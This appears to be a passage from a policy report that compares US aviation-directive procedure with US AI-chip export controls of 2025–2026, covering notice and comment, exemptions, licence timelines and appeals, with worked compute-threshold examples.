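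Even when applied without error, the FAA's method of counting costs leaves out some of what owners lose. Commenters on the cylinder directive asked the FAA to include owners' lost income while their aircraft stood idle. The FAA refused because its manual allows only the initial labour and parts to be counted. It put the cost of installing the 737 MAX software at $85 per aircraft. By the same method, the 1,000-chip cap would cost almost nothing, since firmware takes little labour to install. A fair procedure for chips would also have to count the owner's lost business and the customer's delay.

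### Reaching the same safety another way

An owner who agrees there is a danger may still have a better way to deal with it. Section 39.19 of the aviation regulations lets anyone propose an alternative method of compliance, or a different deadline, if it provides "an acceptable level of safety". The proposal normally goes to the FAA inspector who knows the operator, and then to the manager of the office responsible for the directive.

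Under the FAA's *Alternative Methods of Compliance* (2016), an applicant must identify the aircraft and the paragraph of the directive concerned, describe the alternative in full, and provide data showing that it resolves the unsafe condition. The owner may not use the method before receiving written approval. An owner needs approval even to install a later version of the software named in the directive, unless the directive allows it. The FAA handles urgent requests out of hours, but not for operators who failed to plan ahead.

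An approval can cover one operator or everyone with the same model. The FAA can revoke an individual approval by certified letter, but it may not know who is using a general one, so it issues a new directive instead.

The most useful alternative for the cloud customer would be a later deadline. If the authority let the 2,000 chips stay under the old rules until day 120, the run would finish as planned. The customer could also offer a substitute for the cap, such as letting an inspector watch the run and test the model before release. Because anyone may propose an alternative, the customer could apply even if the chip owner did not. Technically, the authority would only need to sign an exemption, with its own expiry date, for those 2,000 chips.

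Exemptions also make favouritism possible, especially if they are secret. In aviation, the office responsible for a directive can disclose to anyone who holds an approved alternative, when the office approved it and which paragraph it covers, but not the technical details. A similar register for chips would let competitors see who had received more time. The FAA's arrangement is weaker on appeals, because the office that administers the directive also judges the alternatives, and the guidance sets no deadline for its answer.

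### The petition to a court of appeals

An owner who thinks the directive itself is wrong has to go to court. *Judicial review*, section 46110 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, gives anyone with a "substantial interest" in an FAA order 60 days to petition a federal court of appeals. The court accepts a later petition only if there were reasonable grounds for the delay. It may amend the order, set it aside or send the matter back to the FAA, and it may stay the order for good cause in the meantime. It will consider an objection only if somebody raised it with the FAA or there was a good reason for not doing so, so comments also preserve objections for an appeal.

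A petitioner doesn't have to own an aircraft to challenge a directive. In *Fliteline Maintenance v. Hinson* (Benavides, 1996), an engine-repair firm and two individuals challenged a directive on engines they had worked on, and lost on the evidence. If a chip rule would delay a cloud customer's computing run, the customer could similarly argue that it has a substantial interest.

Airmotive, the manufacturer, challenged the cylinder directive. In *Airmotive Engineering Corporation v. Federal Aviation Administration*, Judge Rogers (2018) applied the usual test of whether the agency's action was "arbitrary" or "capricious". The agency must have examined the relevant data and explained how the facts led to its choice. Judges may not replace the agency's judgment with their own, and the agency's factual findings stand if a reasonable person could accept the evidence for them.

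Much of the case concerned how often the cylinders failed. The FAA had calculated that about one cylinder in 1,000 failed, which gives a six-cylinder engine a risk of about one in 166. Airmotive argued for 23 failures among 37,000 cylinders, or 0.62 in 1,000. The court accepted the FAA's figure, which was based on 29 failures among about 28,000 cylinders, and noted that Airmotive's own technical report had given 29 failures among as many as 27,000. It also let the FAA compare these cylinders with the original manufacturer's, which failed far less often. Airmotive lost on every point, but it could dispute the calculation only because the FAA had published the data behind it.

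The judgment came in February 2018, more than 17 months after the directive took effect, so a cloud customer challenging the chip cap would need a stay to get relief sooner. Courts usually grant a stay only if the challenger is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment couldn't repair, and they also weigh the public interest. A customer facing a month's delay might struggle to show such harm, particularly against an authority that says lives are at stake.

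### When a rule upsets earlier investments

The Airmotive cylinders had FAA approval when their owners bought them, just as an accelerator is usually lawful to use at full capacity when it is sold. When an agency changes the rules, US courts ask whether it considered the people who relied on the earlier permission, but they do not treat that permission as a promise that the rules will stay the same.

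In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), which concerned a stricter policy against swearing in broadcasts, the Supreme Court held that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but need not prove the new policy better than the old one. The agency must explain the change in more detail if the new policy contradicts its earlier factual findings, or if people have come to rely heavily on the old policy.

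The Court applied this in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The government had ended deportation protection for certain immigrants who had arrived as children. The Court set the decision aside, partly because the department had not considered how people had built their studies, jobs and families around that protection. Chief Justice Roberts suggested that the department might have considered later end dates for people partway through a fixed-length commitment, such as a degree or a course of medical treatment.

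A training run is also a commitment of fixed length, so an agency under this law would at least have to consider letting runs in progress finish. It could argue that nobody should rely on firmware that expires every 90 days. The government argued similarly in *Regents* that people could not rely on a programme that gave protection for only two years at a time. The Court thought this relevant, but held that the department still had to consider whether people had relied on the programme. After considering the plans of those affected, the agency may still decide that the danger outweighs them.

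Retroactive rules face a stricter limit. In 1981, the government changed its limits on hospital payments without notice and comment, and a court struck the change down. In 1984, the government adopted the same change after notice and comment and applied it to the earlier period, so hospitals had to return money. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot make retroactive rules unless Congress has expressly given it the power.

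The chip cap would probably pass this test, because it governs only computation after day 90. In a separate opinion in *Bowen*, Justice Scalia distinguished rules that change the legal effect of past conduct from rules that only make past investments worth less. He thought an agency could adopt the second kind unless it was unreasonable. The cap would be retroactive in the forbidden sense if it penalised the owner for a 2,000-chip job that ended on day 80, but not if it only halved the resale value of the owner's chips.

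Nuclear reactor operators have firmer protection. US regulations limit "backfitting", the imposition of new requirements on a plant that already has its licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2016) confirmed that protected licensees may file a backfit appeal with the agency if they believe it is using mere guidance to impose new methods on them. A chip regulator could offer owners similar protection, with an exception for urgent dangers.

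### Secret or disputed reasons

Aviation procedure works well partly because an owner can usually see the defect. Commenters sent the FAA photographs of separated cylinders, and one repair company strengthened the case for the directive by reporting 23 failures that the agency had not known about. An authority that caps AI training may be acting on a classified intelligence report, or on a forecast about models that nobody has built. It has no record of past failures to calculate a rate of one in 1,000 from. Experts may disagree about whether large training runs are dangerous, and a chip owner who rents out computing time may not know what its customers are training.

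An airline that ignores a cracked part also risks its own aircraft and crew, whereas a chip owner could lose revenue from a cap that mainly protects other people, so its comments would deserve more suspicion. Advance notice may also defeat the rule. If the authority publishes the proposed cap on day 15, both honest customers and the developer it is most worried about can bring their runs forward. An agency could therefore argue that prior notice was "contrary to the public interest". Courts have accepted similar arguments for price controls, where sellers could raise prices before the rule began.

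Secrecy weakens almost every protection in the aviation system. Nobody can comment usefully on an undisclosed danger or propose another way to prevent it, and a court cannot easily judge whether the evidence was substantial. The FAA still withholds some information. When families of the Ethiopian Airlines crash victims and others asked for the technical analyses behind the 737 MAX repair, it refused because the analyses contained Boeing's trade secrets. It also argued that manufacturers would share less if it published such material. The FAA had released a summary of nearly 100 pages, and said the many technical comments it received showed that this was enough.

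Courts have not set a clear rule on when an agency may withhold data it relied on. The federal appeals court in Washington held in *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008) that an agency could not black out parts of staff studies on which it had relied. The Ninth Circuit, however, upheld a directive in *Restricted Category Aircraft Ass'n v. Sturgell* even though test data from the engine maker Honeywell, much of it apparently proprietary, was missing from the record. The owners' association had not directly challenged the omission or asked the judges to read the data under seal, so the decision offers little guidance on how a court would rule if someone did.

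Aviation law already has a procedure for secret evidence. If the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tells the FAA that a pilot or other certificate holder may be a security threat, the FAA must suspend, revoke or amend the certificate, and must do so immediately if the TSA asks. Under section 46111, a US citizen can have a hearing before an administrative judge who is not bound by either agency's findings. An appeal goes to a panel whose members work outside the TSA, hold the necessary clearance and can see all the relevant documents. The citizen receives written reasons and as much of the evidence as national security permits. After the panel's decision, the citizen can petition a court of appeals.

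This procedure applies to individual decisions, but a similar panel could examine the secret grounds for a general chip rule and publish whether they supported it. The right to appeal would need to be wider than the one in section 46111, which guarantees a hearing only to individual US citizens and so excludes companies and foreign owners.

Foreign aircraft owners have a different protection. The FAA sends its directives to other countries' regulators, and an international convention obliges them to take appropriate action. Each regulator decides what to require of the aircraft on its own register, so a Malaysian airline, for example, can take its objections to the Malaysian authorities. A policy update that several approvers sign would reach the accelerators without a decision by the owner's government, unless that government was one of the approvers.

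## US chip export rules from 2025 to 2026: changes without prior comment

US export controls cover many accelerators even after they leave the country. A data-centre owner in Malaysia, for example, may need a licence from BIS to resell its chips or, since November 2026, to rent large numbers of them to a Chinese company. BIS can change what the owner may lawfully do with the chips, without altering their firmware. It can do so without first publishing a proposal and responding to comments, which the FAA normally must do before changing the rules for aircraft owners.

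### The exemption in the Export Control Reform Act

BIS acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Section 1762 of ECRA exempts BIS's work from the rulemaking provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Unlike the FAA, BIS can therefore skip the proposal, the comment period and the 30-day wait without showing good cause. Section 1762 also bars most lawsuits under the APA.

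In practice, BIS often issues interim final rules and takes comments afterwards, which can have some influence. BIS introduced its first broad controls on AI chips this way in October 2022 and replied to the comments when it revised the controls a year later, although ECRA allowed it to ignore them.

Congress kept a few checks. The President must notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations and explain why, so some legislators learn of a change in advance even if chip owners do not. BIS must also take public comments before it identifies "emerging and foundational" technologies for new controls, but it can usually restrict chips under its general powers instead. The 1979 statute that ECRA replaced contained a similar exemption, but it also stated that Congress wanted export rules published as proposals where practicable. ECRA only directs Commerce to keep the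 public informed of changes.

The Administrative Procedure Act has its own exception for rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function. Courts have often read it narrowly, and several have asked the agency to show that public comment would have had clearly undesirable international consequences. In March 2025 the State Department tried to widen the exception by publishing a notice in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that every federal effort to control the movement of people, goods, services, data or technology across US borders is a foreign affairs function.

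The notice is mostly a backup for BIS, since ECRA already exempts the agency from notice and comment. The notice matters more to agencies without such a statute, such as those that run immigration and customs. Judges don't have to accept it, because they interpret statutes themselves. The foreign-affairs exception is also narrower than section 1762 of ECRA in that it removes the comment period but not the right to sue.

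Both exemptions depend on something crossing a border or changing hands abroad. To cap the chips in a Texas data centre, a US agency would need a different statute, and notice and comment would probably apply. The Texan owner would then have more procedural protection than a Malaysian owner, and can also vote and lobby more easily in the US.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal by press release

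The most ambitious chip rule of this period, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule), never went into operation. It extended licensing for advanced chips to the whole world and added controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most capable AI models. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule sorted countries into three tiers and used national quotas equivalent to about 50,000 high-end GPUs. A country could double its quota through an agreement with the US government.

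BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025, five days before Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president, and made it effective from 13 January. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Comments were due the same day, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS could therefore receive a decisive objection by the deadline but too late to act on it before companies had to comply.

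The new administration dropped the rule just before the deadline. Commerce issued a press release in two versions. The PDF, dated 12 May 2025, said Commerce had "initiated" a rescission, while the web page, dated 13 May, said it had "announced" one. In both, Commerce told companies that officials had instructions not to enforce the rule. But Commerce had not repealed it, and the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations.

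Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether this was legally a rule in its own right. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it can take effect. Congress can then use a special procedure to reject it. ECRA does not exempt BIS from that Act.

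In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026), GAO treated the two announcements in the press release separately. It found that the non-enforcement policy was a rule because it applied to everyone subject to the export regulations, concerned the future, and changed how Commerce would use its powers. Commerce therefore had to submit the policy to Congress before it could take effect. GAO found that the planned rescission was not yet a final action because Commerce had only announced a rulemaking and had taken none of the steps.

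Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. It pointed to a 2018 Justice Department memorandum ordering "zero-tolerance" prosecution of people who entered the country illegally, which GAO had not treated as a rule subject to the Act. GAO answered that the memorandum did not change anyone's legal rights or duties, whereas Commerce had suspended licensing and reporting requirements. Commerce had also predicted a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with a purely internal instruction.

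GAO's decision had little immediate effect on companies because GAO cannot order Commerce to enforce a rule, and the Congressional Review Act largely keeps the courts out of such disputes. BIS issued guidance around 1 June 2026, but guidance cannot repeal a regulation. The formal rescission came on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the press release.

The uncertainty in between affected more than the new restrictions. Morrison Foerster's law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a lack of clarity about parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that had written earlier BIS guidance into the regulations. It was unclear whether that guidance still applied if the whole rule did not. The rule had also created new exceptions that let some exporters ship without a licence. According to GAO, the non-enforcement policy suspended eligibility for these too,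 though they remained in the Code. BIS eventually kept one, for chip manufacturing, and removed several others.

This kind of confusion would be unlikely if chips enforced the rules themselves, because owners could read the installed firmware to see which rules applied. But officials could not informally stop enforcing a bad rule. If the approvers had put the AI Diffusion Rule into a policy update, every chip would have applied it from 15 May until enough approvers signed a replacement, even if officials had announced that they would not enforce it.

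### The affiliates rule

In September 2025 BIS changed a different set of restrictions even faster. Its Entity List names foreign companies and other bodies that generally cannot receive US technology without a licence. Before the change, an unlisted subsidiary was normally free of the restriction, even if a listed company owned all of it. The affiliates rule put a company under the same restrictions as its listed owners if they held at least 50 per cent of it, individually or combined.

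BIS released the rule on 29 September, effective the same day, and it appeared in the Federal Register on 30 September, so businesses had a day's notice at most. A temporary licence allowed certain transactions to continue until 28 November. The comment period closed on 29 October.

Exporters suddenly had to find out who owned each of their foreign customers, which can be very hard where ownership records are private. The government also had a fairly strong reason to act quickly, because a listed company that knew of the change in advance could have cut its stakes in its subsidiaries to 49 per cent, or used them to buy what it needed before the change took effect.

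President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, on 30 October, the day after comments closed, and the two governments agreed a trade truce. As part of the truce, BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November. Businesses that had submitted evidence about the rule's cost got the result they wanted, but they got it because a foreign government had enough bargaining power. A cloud customer in a smaller country could not expect its own government to obtain a similar suspension.

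### A licence for chips already installed

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) finally removed the AI Diffusion Rule and created a new control on deployed accelerators. It was another interim final rule, and took effect on publication, on 19 November. It restricts what data centres abroad may rent to companies (here called "restricted customers") that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

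Data-centre owners had good reason to think such rentals were lawful. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS advised in January 2009 that the export regulations did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not import.

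The new control applies at three points in an accelerator's life:

1. Anyone who exports or transfers the chip needs a licence if they know that it will go to a data centre providing restricted customers with a "significant" amount of computing.
2. If the data centre starts providing that much only after it has the chips, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer needs a licence for the change of use. Morrison Foerster point out that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale.
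3. If the data centre was already providing that much before 19 November, it must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue.

BIS says data centres that miss the February deadline "face future export restrictions". Their installed chips keep working, but they may be unable to buy more. That threat may be nearly as persuasive as a firmware lock to an owner that plans to expand, but it matters less to one that has all the chips it wants or can buy them elsewhere.

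Morrison Foerster also note that BIS makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier rentals to restricted customers. If BIS penalised owners for rentals that its own advice had treated as outside the regulations, the penalties would raise the retroactivity problem the Supreme Court considered in *Bowen*. The February deadline does not raise this problem, because it applies only to computing provided after that date.

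It is unusually hard to say who made this rule. Congress gave the President control over exports and directed him to act primarily through Commerce, and the rule carries BIS's name. But BIS (2026) announced the rule in a press release dated 15 November, which described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's advisers on security policy. Comments go to BIS, so an owner might well wonder whether the people reading them have the power to change the rule.

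The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers will pass them on. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to this list after consulting only one other official, either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the licence requirement if they or their suppliers meet reporting conditions, so two neighbouring data centres in Malaysia can face different rules depending on who owns them.

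### How many chips reach the threshold

A significant amount of computing means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's speed. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, using whichever bit length gives the highest result. Multiplying by the number of bits prevents a chip from scoring higher merely because it does simpler arithmetic.

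Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Perkins Coie's conversion of the old quotas gives almost the same figure, since 790,000,000 TPP divided by 50,000 high-end GPUs is 15,800 each. Dividing the threshold by the rating gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide restricted customers with up to 757 H200s without crossing the threshold. In a January rule on sales to China, BIS (2026) put the H200 and AMD's MI325X in a category below 21,000 TPP, so it would take at least 572 chips in that category to reach the threshold. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are faster, so fewer of them would be needed. If a chip had twice the H200's rating, 379 would cross the threshold.

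Splitting chips between buildings does not necessarily keep a company below the threshold, because BIS adds together "linked" data centres, meaning those networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster suggest that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to restricted customers, and that the threshold and the method of adding up are important subjects for comments. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops or on social media, are exempt whatever their size.

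### The owner's licence and the customer's run

Suppose the data centre in the running example is in Malaysia, the chips are H200s and the cloud customer's parent company is in Shanghai. The customer's 2,000 chips total 31.7 million TPP, well over the threshold. If 19 November is day 0, the licence deadline falls on day 90, when the training run is half finished.

With a licence, the run ends as planned on day 120, 19 March 2027. Without one, an owner with no other restricted customers could cut the customer to 757 chips. The second half would take about 79 days instead of 30, and the run would end around day 169, in early May. This is worse for the customer than the 1,000-chip cap in the original example, under which the run ended on day 150. The owner loses much less, since it can rent the other 1,243 chips to somebody else.

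The owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must obtain the licence. BIS will judge applications case by case. The customer mainly answers questions, because BIS expects data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers. If the owner decides that applying is not worth the effort, the customer has no obvious way to make the owner apply.

Cloud customers have a similarly passive role under the January rule. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that the exporter must give BIS a list of certain intended remote users and the buyer's procedures for checking its customers.

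Any customer can send BIS a public comment on the November rule, and can mark business secrets as confidential if it also supplies a public version. Comments close on 19 January (day 61), which leaves BIS 29 days to amend the rule before the deadline if it agrees with a comment. ECRA does not require BIS to reply to comments.

Suppliers and banks have acted before the deadline. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a 4 December analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, described reports that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro had reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data-centre owners with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had put related loans on hold. The firm counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or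 cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

These reports came about two weeks into a two-month comment period. If BIS narrows the rule in February, an owner that has sold its chips will not be able to buy them back at the same price. Under certain conditions, the rule lets shipments already in transit on 19 November finish their journey by 21 December, but it has no equivalent protection for a half-finished computing run.

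### Speed and secrecy against prior comment

BIS took comments on all three rules only after they had legally taken effect.

| | AI Diffusion Rule | Affiliates rule | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 15 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 19 November 2026 |
| In effect from | 13 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 19 November 2026 |
| Comments closed or close | 15 May 2025 | 29 October 2025 | 19 January 2027 |
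| Main date for compliance | 15 May 2025 | Immediately, with a temporary licence for some transactions | Immediately for new transactions, 17 February 2027 for existing services |
| What happened next | Never enforced, rescinded after 18 months | Suspended from 10 November 2025 | In force |

One of the government's arguments for issuing rules without prior comment is that notice would let people import chips or sign long rental contracts before the final rule. Officials may also have secret intelligence, or want to save a restriction for use in a negotiation. BIS justifies the remote-access rule by citing the danger that people will use rented chips to train models for weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation, and calls the rule a "logical extension" of controls on the chips themselves.

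There is good evidence that restricted chips reach China despite the existing controls. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up there. They also found that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Smuggling doesn't account for all of that gap, because China counts goods by where they were made and the category includes ordinary servers. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers take computers with Nvidia chips into China.

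But smuggling is already illegal, and it mainly shows that BIS needs better enforcement. The remote-access rule restricts open rentals that BIS had treated as outside its regulations for 17 years. BIS had also raised this gap publicly when it asked for comments on remote access in October 2023. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would have made US cloud companies identify their foreign customers, and allowed three months for comments. After three years of public discussion, it's hard to argue that a few more weeks would have revealed anything secret.

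Industry argues that officials make expensive mistakes when they don't consult companies first. When BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the government had rushed it out days before a change of president without meaningful input from industry. Four months later, the next administration called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". A comment period might not have saved the rule, since the dispute was largely about policy, but it would have shown earlier how strongly companies and allied governments objected.

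Comments would be more useful on the details of the remote-access rule. Data-centre operators know better than BIS how often two sites share work, or whether an owner can find out who a customer's ultimate parent company is. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, so a commenter might have asked BIS why renting 1,000 chips in Johor is more dangerous than renting the same number in Texas.

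Companies also have an interest in delay, because every extra month of sales is worth money, so their comments need some scepticism.

The argument for surprise is much stronger for new shipments than for installed chips. Someone who hears that BIS will restrict a shipment next month can bring it forward. But BIS already gave existing data centres 90 days to continue as before, and it could have used that time to take comments on a proposal. On 19 November, it could have restricted new exports and new rentals immediately and proposed the rule for existing services. If comments had closed on day 45 and the final rule had come out on day 60, owners would have had 30 days' notice of the final terms and the same deadline of 17 February. Fifteen days is very little time to read comments on a complicated rule, and BIS might have needed another month or two. That delay would have let some restricted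 customers finish their runs, which is a serious drawback if the models are as dangerous as BIS fears.

Commerce can also consult without publishing everything. ECRA lets it appoint technical advisory committees, which include people from industry and can discuss sensitive subjects in closed meetings. These committees can catch a badly drafted definition before it takes effect. But their members tend to come from companies that already deal with BIS, so a small cloud customer abroad is unlikely to be represented. BIS can also restrict a single company by sending it a letter, which avoids even the limited publicity of an interim final rule.

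### The Chip Security Act

Congress has taken far longer over the Chip Security Act, which would make Commerce require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. Legislators introduced it in May 2025 and revised it in public. By July 2026, there was a move to add it and two other export measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In November, a spy scandal involving Nvidia gave the act new momentum. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson on a growing consensus for limits on chip exports to China.

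Politico reported on 3 December that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, now supported the measures, which he had not previously backed (relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His approval was the last that congressional leaders needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the text of the defence bill, and neither house had voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law unless somebody removes it from the bill at the last moment.

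This slow route gave chip companies many chances to object. The Semiconductor Industry Association attacked the tracking requirements in March 2026, and Rehman suspects that industry pressure is why the later version allows more time than the original. Negotiators also softened the three-bill package's restrictions on chipmaking equipment, so that companies such as ASML of the Netherlands would need US permission to service certain machines in China but would not face an outright ban. These companies didn't need a hearing because they could reach the people drafting the law, which would have been much harder for a cloud customer in Brazil.

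The latest public version, the House committee's text of March 2026, leaves the choice of mechanism to Commerce. The mechanism must reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, using "feasible and appropriate" techniques. According to Newsroom America, Commerce could choose statements from the company or location signals from the chip instead of inspections. An inspection interrupts the owner's staff for a day, whereas a location signal might need new firmware and would continue for as long as the chip is in use.

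Before choosing a mechanism, Commerce must consult the State, Defense and Energy departments. The clause that creates the duty does not require Commerce to consult manufacturers, owners or cloud customers. The clause also does not offer an appeal to owners who think the chosen mechanism is unreasonable, or whose chips appear to be in the wrong country because of a faulty location check.

General law might not require notice and comment either. If Commerce imposes the requirement by amending the export regulations under ECRA, section 1762 will again exempt it from notice and comment. If the Act is a separate source of authority, a manufacturer could argue that the ordinary procedure applies, though Commerce would probably invoke the foreign-affairs exception. Congress could settle this by adding one sentence that requires a public proposal.

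Such a requirement would have few drawbacks here. Smugglers have been able to read the bill since May 2025, and Commerce would have up to a year to act, long enough for a proposal, 60 days of comments and a reasoned reply. It would also be useful, because the industry has given two answers on whether the tracking is feasible, and Nvidia never put in writing the one that Representative Foster recalls. In a formal comment, Nvidia would have to choose one answer and show its evidence.

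The AI Overwatch Act, one of the other two bills, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to stop licences for other advanced chips. Exporters would have to wait for the 30 days to end, but Congress could not use that period to overturn a licence refusal by BIS.

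## Export licences: refusals, letters and the appeal to the Under Secretary

Under the remote-access rule of November 2026, the owner of a Malaysian data centre needs a licence to rent 2,000 H200s to a company whose parent is in Shanghai, and BIS decides each request on its facts. American law usually requires more procedure for individual decisions like this than for rules, and licence applicants do get more. BIS must give them written reasons for a refusal and allow them to appeal, but the appeal goes to the Under Secretary, who runs BIS.

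### Ninety days for a decision

Under *Part 750* of its export regulations, BIS has 90 days from registering a licence application to decide it or refer it to the President. BIS considers the goods, their intended use, the reliability of everyone involved and any available intelligence. Within nine days it must act on the application, usually by approving it, announcing that it intends to refuse it, or asking the Defense, State and Energy departments for their views.

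A department that wants a refusal must give its reasons and cite the law behind them. One that sends no recommendation within 30 days counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the application can go through several more stages:

| Stage | Time allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| BIS's first review | 9 days | 9 |
| Recommendations from the other departments | 30 days | 39 |
| Decision by the chair of the Operating Committee | 14 days | 53 |
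| Time for a dissenting department to object | 5 days | 58 |
| Majority vote of the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 11 days | 69 |
| Time for a dissenting department to object | 5 days | 74 |
| Majority vote of the Export Administration Review Board, which the Secretary of Commerce chairs | 11 days | 85 |
| Time for a dissenting department to appeal to the President | 5 days | 90 |

A department here has no veto, unlike an approver in the basic flexHEG procedure, and can only escalate the decision to someone more senior. The applicant can't escalate it, but BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)* describes one chance to be heard, at an open session where the chair considers any information the applicant gives in person.

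The departments can act as a check on BIS only if they have the same information. GAO recommended that Commerce give them access to all relevant information and consult them before changing a licence's conditions, and Commerce agreed.

CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* traces the timetable to an executive order that Congress wrote into law in 2018. BIS can stop the clock in certain cases, such as while it waits for an applicant to answer a question. Despite the timetable, the average time for a decision rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025, even though BIS processed nearly 20 per cent fewer applications, according to official figures cited by the US-China Business Council (2026), a trade group. Only 30 per cent of the companies in the council's survey thought that BIS largely or moderately kept to its own procedures and timelines. These companies are not neutral,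 because they want licences, but the official averages support them.

Some applicants may wait much longer than the average. A July 2026 letter to BIS, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, cites reports that the agency was holding routine applications indefinitely. These applicants may have nothing to appeal, because the time for an appeal runs from the date on BIS's written notice, and BIS issues no notice while an application is undecided. Chip owners under the flexHEG design could have the same problem if an operating licence failed to arrive.

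### The letter before a refusal

BIS must tell an applicant in writing within five days of deciding that it intends to refuse a licence. The letter must give the legal basis and, as far as national security and foreign policy permit, the specific considerations behind the decision. It must also describe any changes that would make BIS reconsider, name an official who can discuss the case, and explain how to appeal. The applicant has 20 days to reply. If BIS has not announced a different decision by the 45th day after the letter, the refusal becomes final without further notice.

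George Eldridge had a similar opportunity to answer before his disability benefits stopped. The most useful part of the letter is probably the list of possible changes, because it gives the applicant something to negotiate over. BIS might accept fewer chips, for instance, or regular inspections of what the customer is training.

Suppose the Malaysian owner applies on day 0, when the remote-access rule takes effect, and the departments all recommend refusal by day 39. BIS sends its letter on day 44. The owner must reply by day 64, and if BIS does not change its mind, the refusal becomes final on day 89. The owner needs the licence by day 90. If the departments disagree and use all the time allowed at every stage, the application reaches the President on day 90, and Part 750 sets no deadline for the President's decision.

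The cloud customer has no formal part in this process. BIS writes to the applicant, so the customer sees the reasons only if the owner shares them.

A company that already holds a licence has less protection than one whose application BIS is about to refuse. Licences generally last four years, but BIS may revise, suspend or revoke them "without notice". It can also stop a shipment on its way and order it returned or unloaded at a port. Under the *Mathews* test, someone who already relies on a permission would normally have a stronger claim to a warning than someone applying for one. The case for acting without warning is fairly clear when a ship is carrying chips to a smuggler, but it is weaker when a data centre has been renting out the same chips for a year and a sudden revocation could stop a customer's training run overnight.

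### The appeal to the Under Secretary

BIS's *Part 756* allows "any person directly and adversely affected" by an administrative action of BIS to appeal to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads the agency. The procedure is short:

1. The appeal must arrive within 45 days of the date on BIS's notice. It must contain the full written case and explain precisely how the decision harms the appellant.
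2. An appellant who wants an informal hearing must ask for it when filing. The Under Secretary can refuse. Any hearing normally takes place in Washington, and the appellant can speak only about material that it has already submitted or that Commerce has made available.
3. The Under Secretary decides "within a reasonable time", in writing and with reasons, or gives the job to another BIS official.
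4. The decision is final. Until then, BIS's original action stands unless the Under Secretary grants a stay.

Some decisions fall outside the procedure altogether:

- Issuing, amending or revoking a regulation. Anybody may ask BIS to change one at any time, but BIS does not have to treat the request as an appeal.
- Decisions on requests to remove or modify an entry on the Entity List, the Unverified List or the list of military end users.
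- Penalties and most orders that bar a company from exporting, which have their own procedures.
- Decisions on whether exporters can use one particular licence exception for certain military equipment.

The first exclusion matters most to data-centre owners. The Malaysian owner could appeal against the refusal of its licence, but not against the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP that required it to apply for one. An owner who loses the appeal will find it hard to challenge the decision in court, because ECRA bars most lawsuits under the Administrative Procedure Act.

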